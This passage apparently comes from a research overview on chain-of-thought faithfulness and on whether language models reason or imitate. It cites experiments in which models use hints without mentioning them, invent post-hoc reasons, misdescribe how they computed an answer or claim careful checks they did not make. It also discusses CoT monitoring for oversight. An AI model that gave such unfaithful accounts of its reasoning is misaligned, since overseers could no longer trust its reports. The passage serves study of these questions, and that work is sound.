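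As the share of swapped records in the training data rose, accuracy fell and then recovered. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as evidence that consistency matters more than meaning. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on a mixture of correct and swapped records can't determine when to rely on the search it has just written.

They also checked the normal models' records with a program that replayed every operation. In the corridor mazes, 97.7% of the correct paths came with a fully valid record, which is a close match given that one error in any five-token operation makes the whole record invalid. The match was weaker on longer problems. In a separate test with less training data, 87.9% of the correct paths had valid records at familiar lengths, but only 51.8% did when the search took 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

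Reinforcement learning (RL) weakened the link further in one case. In mazes with random walls, it raised the normal model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. We might expect this from training that rewards only the final path. In the corridor mazes, however, the share of valid records stayed at about 98%.

The maze result doesn't hold for every task. The content of the steps made a large difference in Prystawski and colleagues' artificial worlds and in FrozenLake. Whether their content matters seems to depend on the problem and on what the training rewards.

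### How much of a long chain matters?

Reasoning models write much longer chains, so researchers have tried to measure the effect of each step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, at Northeastern University and Berkeley, slightly changed the numbers in a step and asked the model for its answer immediately afterwards. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The step's score is

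½ × (|p₁ − p₂| + |p₃ − p₄|)

Each p is the probability that the model gives its original final answer. The earlier steps are intact for p₁ and p₂ and changed for p₃ and p₄. The step being tested is in its original form for p₁ and p₃ and altered for p₂ and p₄. If the four probabilities are 0.90, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.30, the differences within the two pairs are 0.02 and 0.10, and the score is their average, 0.06. Comparing p₃ with p₄ can reveal the effect of a step that only repeats earlier information.

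The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, and in some the model appeared to check its work.

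These figures probably overstate how much of the text is useless, because the model has to answer right after the step being scored. In a long seating puzzle, a model that had written only the first row would have to guess the final arrangement, whether or not that row was correct. The row would score close to zero even though every later row depends on it. Later steps did score higher on average, as we would expect if the scores have this problem.

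The researchers also found that accuracy held up well when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. However, the remaining steps may contain results from the deleted ones. For example, when multiplying 7 by 26, deleting 7 × 2 = 14 does no harm if the chain still includes 10 × 14 = 140.

Training a model to write less gives better evidence that some of the text is unnecessary. After training on 300 shortened chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used an average of 488 tokens on MATH instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper reports a 66% reduction, but these token counts give 33%.) About a third of the original text was therefore unnecessary for the retrained model.

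### Models that notice the edit

An unchanged answer can also mean that the model corrected the error. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of nine open-weight reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They deleted everything after the edit and had each model continue eight times. The edits included a wrong step, a made-up fact, random characters, a passage from Wikipedia and the start of an unrelated chain of thought.

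In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a number that is 12 less than nine times N. So 500 + N = 9N − 12, and N is 64. The researchers inserted a false rule that the difference is always 10. The model wrote that this wasn't right, went back to the question and gave the correct relationship. When they inserted a passage about slavery and the American Civil War, it wrote that the passage had nothing to do with the problem.

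For most models and edits, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. The strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, when they could reason between them. These results are mainly evidence of error correction, and they suggest that the models were reading their own text. Sentences expressing doubt became more common after most edits, then returned to their usual level within about five sentences.

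The wording of the chain also affected accuracy. On logic problems, when researchers inserted the start of an unrelated chain 10% of the way through, adding "Wait" after it raised the success rate by 20.5 points. Rewording what the model had already written, while keeping the meaning, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. The rewording removed many expressions of doubt, and several models then wrote much shorter chains. Lanham and colleagues' older model had been insensitive to rewording, but its four-sentence chains had little room for doubt or correction.

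Recovery depended more on the model than on the text it was given. When the strong QwQ-32B continued an edited chain from the smallest model, it solved 97.1% of the problems. The smallest model solved only 67.1% when it continued chains from QwQ. All nine models had originally solved every problem, so the results don't show how well models would spot a mistake in a problem near the limit of their ability.

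### Influences the text doesn't mention

Researchers also test for influences that the steps never mention, which changing the steps can't reveal. They ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert prefers option B. If the model switches to B when the note is included, the note influenced the answer. As Zhao, Sun and colleagues note, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models may rely on such hints without mentioning them.

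The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that an earlier experiment of this kind ruled out the simplest picture, in which the question determines the chain of thought and the chain alone determines the answer. If a hint changes the answer without appearing in any of the chains, the prompt must also affect the answer by another route.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since a short text can't describe everything that happens inside a large network. Under other tests, many of the chains with missing hints counted as faithful, including more than half of them for some models. The objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, but the omission still matters to a reader if the hint decided the answer.

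Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden influences without adding hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both of these questions. Its written reasoning correctly compared the hemispheres for the first question, but for the second it treated "south of" as having no useful meaning for places on different continents.

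Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on such questions.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking mode | 1.84% |
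| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking mode | 0.04% |

The reasoning models in the table did much better, although several generations of newer models have since replaced them. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, so ambiguity could account for the lowest rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when it could write up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024, partly because it invented reasons to answer questions it had previously declined.

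The two wordings may also have led the model to retrieve different facts, in which case it wasn't justifying an answer it was already biased towards. Different facts can't explain every case, though, because for the typical model with enough flagged pairs to analyse, 18% of those pairs involved the same facts but a different argument.

The fault was different in mathematics, where models reached the right answer through an invalid step. One problem from the Putnam, a difficult university competition, asks for which n there are positive whole numbers with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But to rule out every larger n, it tried just one set of numbers with n = 2, then claimed to have examined the constraints carefully. In a separate chat, the same model identified the step as illogical. For all three developers in the test, models with a reasoning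 mode took such shortcuts less often than the developer's ordinary models.

### Evidence from inside the models

A model's behaviour can suggest that it was biased towards an answer before it wrote its reasons, but showing this directly requires examining its internal states. Arcuschin and colleagues found that these states partly encoded the bias towards yes or no before the model wrote any reasoning. So at least some of the written reasoning supported a bias that already existed.

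Zhao, Sun and colleagues changed a model's internal states to see whether they could make it use a step. They took the average difference between its states at high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the model's states while the model processed a chosen step. In some cases, the model had written a correct check of its work but still gave a wrong answer based on altered earlier steps. At best, the change corrected about 51% of these answers. The text was the same with and without the change, so a reader couldn't have known from it whether the model would use the check.

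Hidden computation can also include useful planning. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial school-maths problems and examined their internal states. Before writing the first step, the models had usually worked out which quantities the solution would need. The written solutions left out this planning, so they showed only part of the models' reasoning.

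In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1. It gave this explanation after answering, so it was not a chain of thought, but it shows that a model can misdescribe the method it used to reach a correct answer.

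### Should the tokens be called thoughts?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that researchers should stop assuming the written steps show how a model thinks. They hold, as Kambhampati does in his account of approximate retrieval, that the steps can help a model without having a meaning that readers can rely on.

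Much of their evidence comes from the maze experiments, but they also describe studies of ordinary language. In one, models trained on incorrect steps for answering questions did better than models trained on correct steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1's long chains were the most useful for training smaller models, although people found them the hardest to follow. In a third, showing people a chain of thought or a summary of it made them trust the answer more, whether the answer was right or wrong.

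The last result is a good reason for caution regardless of how the models work. Fluent steps can make a wrong answer more convincing, and most users can't check the steps for themselves. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend verifying the answer instead of the steps. They make an exception for commands that a model sends to other software, because those have to mean something outside the model.

Their case is weaker as a description of what the text does. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, models responded to the content of the edits, objecting to a false rule and an irrelevant passage for different reasons. This is hard to explain if the content of the text is incidental, though it doesn't prove that the words match the internal computation. Training may gradually weaken the connection between the text and the computation. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told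 Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage faithful chains of thought.

The main reply is that a chain of thought should be more informative when the model can't do the task without it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which proposes reading chains of thought to detect dangerous behaviour, calls this the "necessity to think out loud". It adds that models may also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't have to. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly compares the text to a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning. METR's experiments suggest that the text might contain enough information to monitor a model in practice, even if it leaves things out.

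This would explain why a model may not mention a simple hint, which it can use without writing out any steps. A plan with dozens of dependent steps is harder to carry out that way. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the written steps mattered most on the algebra problems that the model rarely solved without them.

But a model can need the tokens without making them readable. The clearest example is the models that wrote search records for the wrong maze, which needed the extra text even though a reader could learn nothing from it about the maze they were given. An ordinary language model is more likely to store a result in words because it has already learned what they mean, but it may lose that tendency with further training. When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, also an ordinary language model, the results were largely the same as for the models trained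 from scratch.

### What can a reader infer?

A model may have reasoned even if its written steps misdescribe how it reached the answer. Claude did add 36 and 59, although it described the wrong method. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that people also misreport how they reached their conclusions. To conclude that a model didn't reason, we would need evidence about its computation or about how it handles unfamiliar problems.

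A sensible chain of thought doesn't show that the model reasoned as the text describes. The model may have settled on the answer first, used a hint it didn't mention or ignored the check it wrote. If the text doesn't mention an influence, that is weak evidence that the influence was absent. For this reason, Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using the text to identify unreliable answers, not to certify good ones.

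These limits matter most when the reason for an answer is important and the answer is hard to verify. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 42 recent medical AI papers that used chains of thought, 16 also treated them as a way to interpret the model. A doctor who reads such a chain can check its medical claims, but not whether some unmentioned detail of the patient's record decided the recommendation. By contrast, a reader can accept a mathematical proof if every step is correct and the steps establish the conclusion, even if the model reached the result in some other way.

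## Do reinforcement learning and new mathematical proofs show more than imitation?

Reinforcement learning and the new proofs are both evidence against the idea that models only imitate, but the proofs are much stronger evidence. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers whatever text leads to them, yet it may mostly make a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. In 2026, models proved results that nobody had proved before, so they can't have copied the proofs. These systems are all trained reasoning models or teams of agents built on them. Their results therefore show what a chain of thought can achieve after such training, and are only weak evidence of what prompting does for an ordinary model.

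### Rewarding answers instead of copying solutions

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) counts any departure from the written solution as an error, even if the model has found a correct solution by another method. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave the model no written solution to match. DeepSeek skipped SFT because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 training updates, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

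During this training the model's chains of thought grew steadily longer, and it more often checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. In one example, the model stopped partway through solving an equation and wrote that it was having an "aha moment". Kambhampati points out that the phrase itself proves nothing, but the model did then go back to the beginning and redo the algebra.

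When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate. The most readable text was therefore not quite the text that worked best, which is odd if the model gains only by resembling human solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a later round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. Many of these were the model's own best solutions, so this round partly trained R1 to imitate itself.

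Unlike SFT, RL can only reinforce text that the model already writes. If a model makes 16 attempts at a question and all of them are wrong, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has about a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16, while a model that solves it once in a million attempts will almost never have one.

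### New ability or better reliability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

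pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and RL makes the model much better at one of them but unable to solve the other:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The RL-trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the original model can solve more of the test problems given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of one set of mathematics problems before RL than after it. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The original model also gave high probabilities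 to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two AIME problems.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought solved more problems than the original model at every value of k. This counts against the assumption that imitation is a shallower kind of training than RL.

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A stricter measure would count an attempt only if the steps were also correct, which might remove much of the original model's advantage. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the chains for the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for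 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole result, but the samples are small, and one sound chain per problem doesn't show how many of the other successes were guesses.

Another objection is that the training was too short or used the wrong problems. In their most detailed experiments, Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems, whereas R1-Zero trained on about 200,000. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, and they left open whether much more training would take a model beyond the abilities it started with. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can do so. This would fit Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding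 that small models learned to solve hard equations only when their training included easier ones.

Ability and reliability also can't be cleanly separated on long problems, because errors compound. A model that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step solution more than a third of the time, but one that gets 90% right would do so about once in 38,000 attempts. The more reliable model can therefore solve problems that the other almost never does, without taking any new kind of step.

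Yue and colleagues' result concerns where the ability comes from, so even if they are right, it doesn't support the imitation thesis. Before RL, their models had learned mainly by predicting text, and they sometimes solved the hardest AIME problems with long, correct chains that included checks. If those chains are reasoning, the models had already learned to reason.

### Inheriting another model's habits

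A model trained on another model's chains of thought also picks up that model's habits, including bad ones. For *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to about 500,000 mathematics problems. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned four smaller models on each set. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

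| Model | Trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains | Trained on gpt-oss-120b's chains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

R1's chains often jumped to a new idea without following the last one very far, while gpt-oss-120b's pursued one line of deduction for longer. The smaller models picked up these patterns, and those trained on R1's chains often got stuck in side branches. When the researchers removed the chains that branched most often, accuracy rose by 3.6% on average, even though the models had less training data. Deleting random steps from gpt-oss-120b's chains did serious harm, but deleting them from R1's made little difference.

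These models clearly imitate the form of reasoning, as sceptics say, but that form affected how many new problems they could solve. The models predicted R1's text much more accurately than gpt-oss-120b's, yet did worse after training on it. Imitating a chain of thought and solving problems are evidently different skills, and a model can improve at one without improving as much at the other.

### The unit distance problem

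The strongest evidence against pure imitation comes from problems that nobody had solved. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if you choose its spacing carefully. With a spacing of 1/5, a point can have 12 neighbours at distance 1, because 25 = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4². A spacing of 1/√65 raises this to 16.

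Erdős showed that grids can have at least n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs, where C is a constant. The C/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this number grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has substantially more pairs, and most experts agreed.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved them wrong. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed, in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), that δ can be 0.014. Nobody knows the true rate, and the best upper limit is still about n^(4/3).

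The proof builds on the reason grids work. The point a units across and b units up corresponds to the number a + bi, where i² = −1. Then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and both are √65 from zero. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of choices but also makes the distances longer, so the grid needs more points.

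The model kept a fixed set of t primes and used larger and larger number systems, called number fields. In a suitable field of size f, each prime splits into f pairs of factors instead of one. That gives tf choices between two factors, and 2^(tf) combinations. Some combinations are unusable because they don't correspond to actual numbers in the field, but this reduces the total by at most a factor of Hᶠ, where H stays the same as f grows. At least

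2^(tf) / Hᶠ = (2ᵗ / H)ᶠ

usable numbers remain, all at distance 1 from zero. If 2ᵗ is larger than H, their number grows exponentially with f.

These numbers act as steps between the points of a regular lattice in a space with f coordinates, each of which is itself a point in a plane. Each step has length 1 in every coordinate. The model took a bounded piece of the lattice and kept only the first coordinate of each point, so the steps still have length 1. No two points land in the same place. The number of points grows at most exponentially with f, so each point has on average at least a fixed power of n neighbours at distance 1, as the theorem requires.

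Mathematicians already knew how to build infinite towers of such fields, but the model had to find towers in which 2ᵗ exceeds H. Its fields depended on a number ℓ that could be arbitrarily large. The logarithm of H grew roughly like ℓ × log ℓ, while the number of usable primes grew like ℓ², so 2ᵗ exceeds H when ℓ is large enough.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics and had no program guiding its search for a proof. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The company's paper, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, reproduces the prompt and the model's final answer word for word. Another AI wrote the prompt, which required a full proof or disproof and ruled out partial progress. A second AI system graded the answer as probably correct before any mathematician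 looked at it.

OpenAI released what it calls an abridged version of the chain of thought, not the original. According to Quanta Magazine, two experts wrote this version with the help of another OpenAI model. People outside the company therefore can't use it to test whether the original model's steps were faithful, but it does give some idea of how the search went. Nine mathematicians discuss it in a companion paper, Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). One of them, Arul Shankar, notes that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. It moved quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

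The mathematicians recognised most of the ingredients. Others had used towers of number fields to construct codes and to pack spheres, and had counted combinations of prime factors in a similar way. The main new idea was to let the size of the field grow without limit while keeping the primes fixed. Sawin explains that people had missed it because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one field and take more and more points from it. This gives essentially the same bound for every field, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number fields of limited size, and had also thought of letting the size grow but found the idea daunting.

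The companion paper's contributors differ over how much this shows. Shankar concludes that current models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them out. Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper for a leading mathematics journal without hesitation, but was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof of the conjecture, which would probably have needed a major new idea. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same group of experts would have found the counterexample about as quickly if anyone had asked them to look for one, though nobody had a reason to ask.

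### Other mathematical results

Two months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that a map made of polynomials can always be reversed by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. This determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) reverses it. The new map, in three dimensions, meets the condition on the determinant, but no polynomial map reverses it. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), explains that a map can be reversed close to any given point whenever this determinant is never zero, so the new map can be reversed near every point but not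 as a whole. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program.

Later results went beyond counterexamples. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that the August results included a general theorem about playing many copies of a two-player quantum game at once. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes spending a couple of years on that subject as a graduate student. Another August result showed that even approximate answers to the closest vector problem are hard to compute. The problem is to find the point of a lattice nearest to a given target, and it matters for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson,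 in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, singles out a new lower limit on the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers.

Some earlier results relied more obviously on search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to drive an optimization process, so it suits only problems that involve maximizing or minimizing a number. In November 2025, four mathematicians, including Tao, published its results on 67 such problems, including some improvements on the best known solutions. People still had to put each problem into a suitable form, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains.

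### From a new proof to reasoning

The argument from these results is that a model that writes a correct proof of an unsolved problem must have reasoned its way to it, because the training data could not have contained such a proof.

Whether a proof is new needs checking in each case. In late 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only retrieved solutions already in the literature, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. By contrast, the experts who examined the unit distance proof knew of no earlier one. When Cook asked Claude about the Jacobian conjecture just after the discovery of a counterexample, Claude still answered that nobody had found one (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026).

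One could reply to the second part that the model recombined known methods, tried a huge number of possibilities, or relied on something else to pick the correct answer. The table shows how well each reply fits the main cases.

| Result | Known methods | Large search | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Fits well, apart from the growing fields | Fits partly | Fits poorly, because checking came after the answer |
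| Jacobian conjecture | Unclear | Unclear | Programs soon confirmed the map, but the role of checking in the discovery is unclear |
| AlphaEvolve's 67 problems | Unclear | Fits very well | Fits well, because the number being optimized shows which candidates are better |

The unit distance proof recombines existing ideas, but that is a poor argument against the model having reasoned. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) points out that the model worked with ideas mathematicians had already explored, but adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. The model also solved a new combination of familiar steps, which Zhao and colleagues' small models failed to do. It had to work out that the number of primes would outgrow the logarithm of H, because no earlier paper had needed that fact for this purpose.

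Gowers considers how long a hint an expert would need to find a proof. An expert who needs a k-bit hint could instead try all 2ᵏ possible hints, so 20 bits would mean about a million attempts. "Look for a counterexample" is only one bit, though it was a surprising hint here. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short hint, which would put it within reach of a system that can try many unpromising routes. Two later results fit this guess. GPT-5.5 also found a disproof when a mathematician gave it a small hint, according to Understanding AI. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a many-agent system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and without internet access, that reached the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration.

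But the internal model solved the problem about half the time with its largest token budget, so its success wasn't one lucky attempt among millions. It searched largely within its own chain of thought, where it had to recognise which ideas were worth pursuing, as mathematicians do. The stronger concern is selection, because OpenAI tried the model on many problems and people hear mostly about the successes. Noam Brown of OpenAI said of the August results that the company had tried other major problems and failed. This selection makes the proofs a poor guide to how often models succeed, but it doesn't explain how they wrote the correct ones.

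Outside checking matters most when a system produces many wrong answers and a program picks out the right one. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that this is one straightforward reason the best systems work. But it explains little about the unit distance proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI indicated that the model didn't use Lean, a common proof checker, and at a success rate of one in two, a checker would need to check only about two attempts to find a correct one. Checking probably mattered more during training, when RL rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify, but learning this way doesn't make the resulting ability less real.

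The unit distance proof can still count as approximate retrieval if that term includes choosing pieces of training data, adapting them to a new purpose and calculating whether they fit. That definition would also include most of what the mathematicians did when they simplified the proof. The Jacobian counterexample is less informative about chain of thought. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which terms appear in the map but not why they have those particular coefficients, so the result alone gives little indication of how the model found it.
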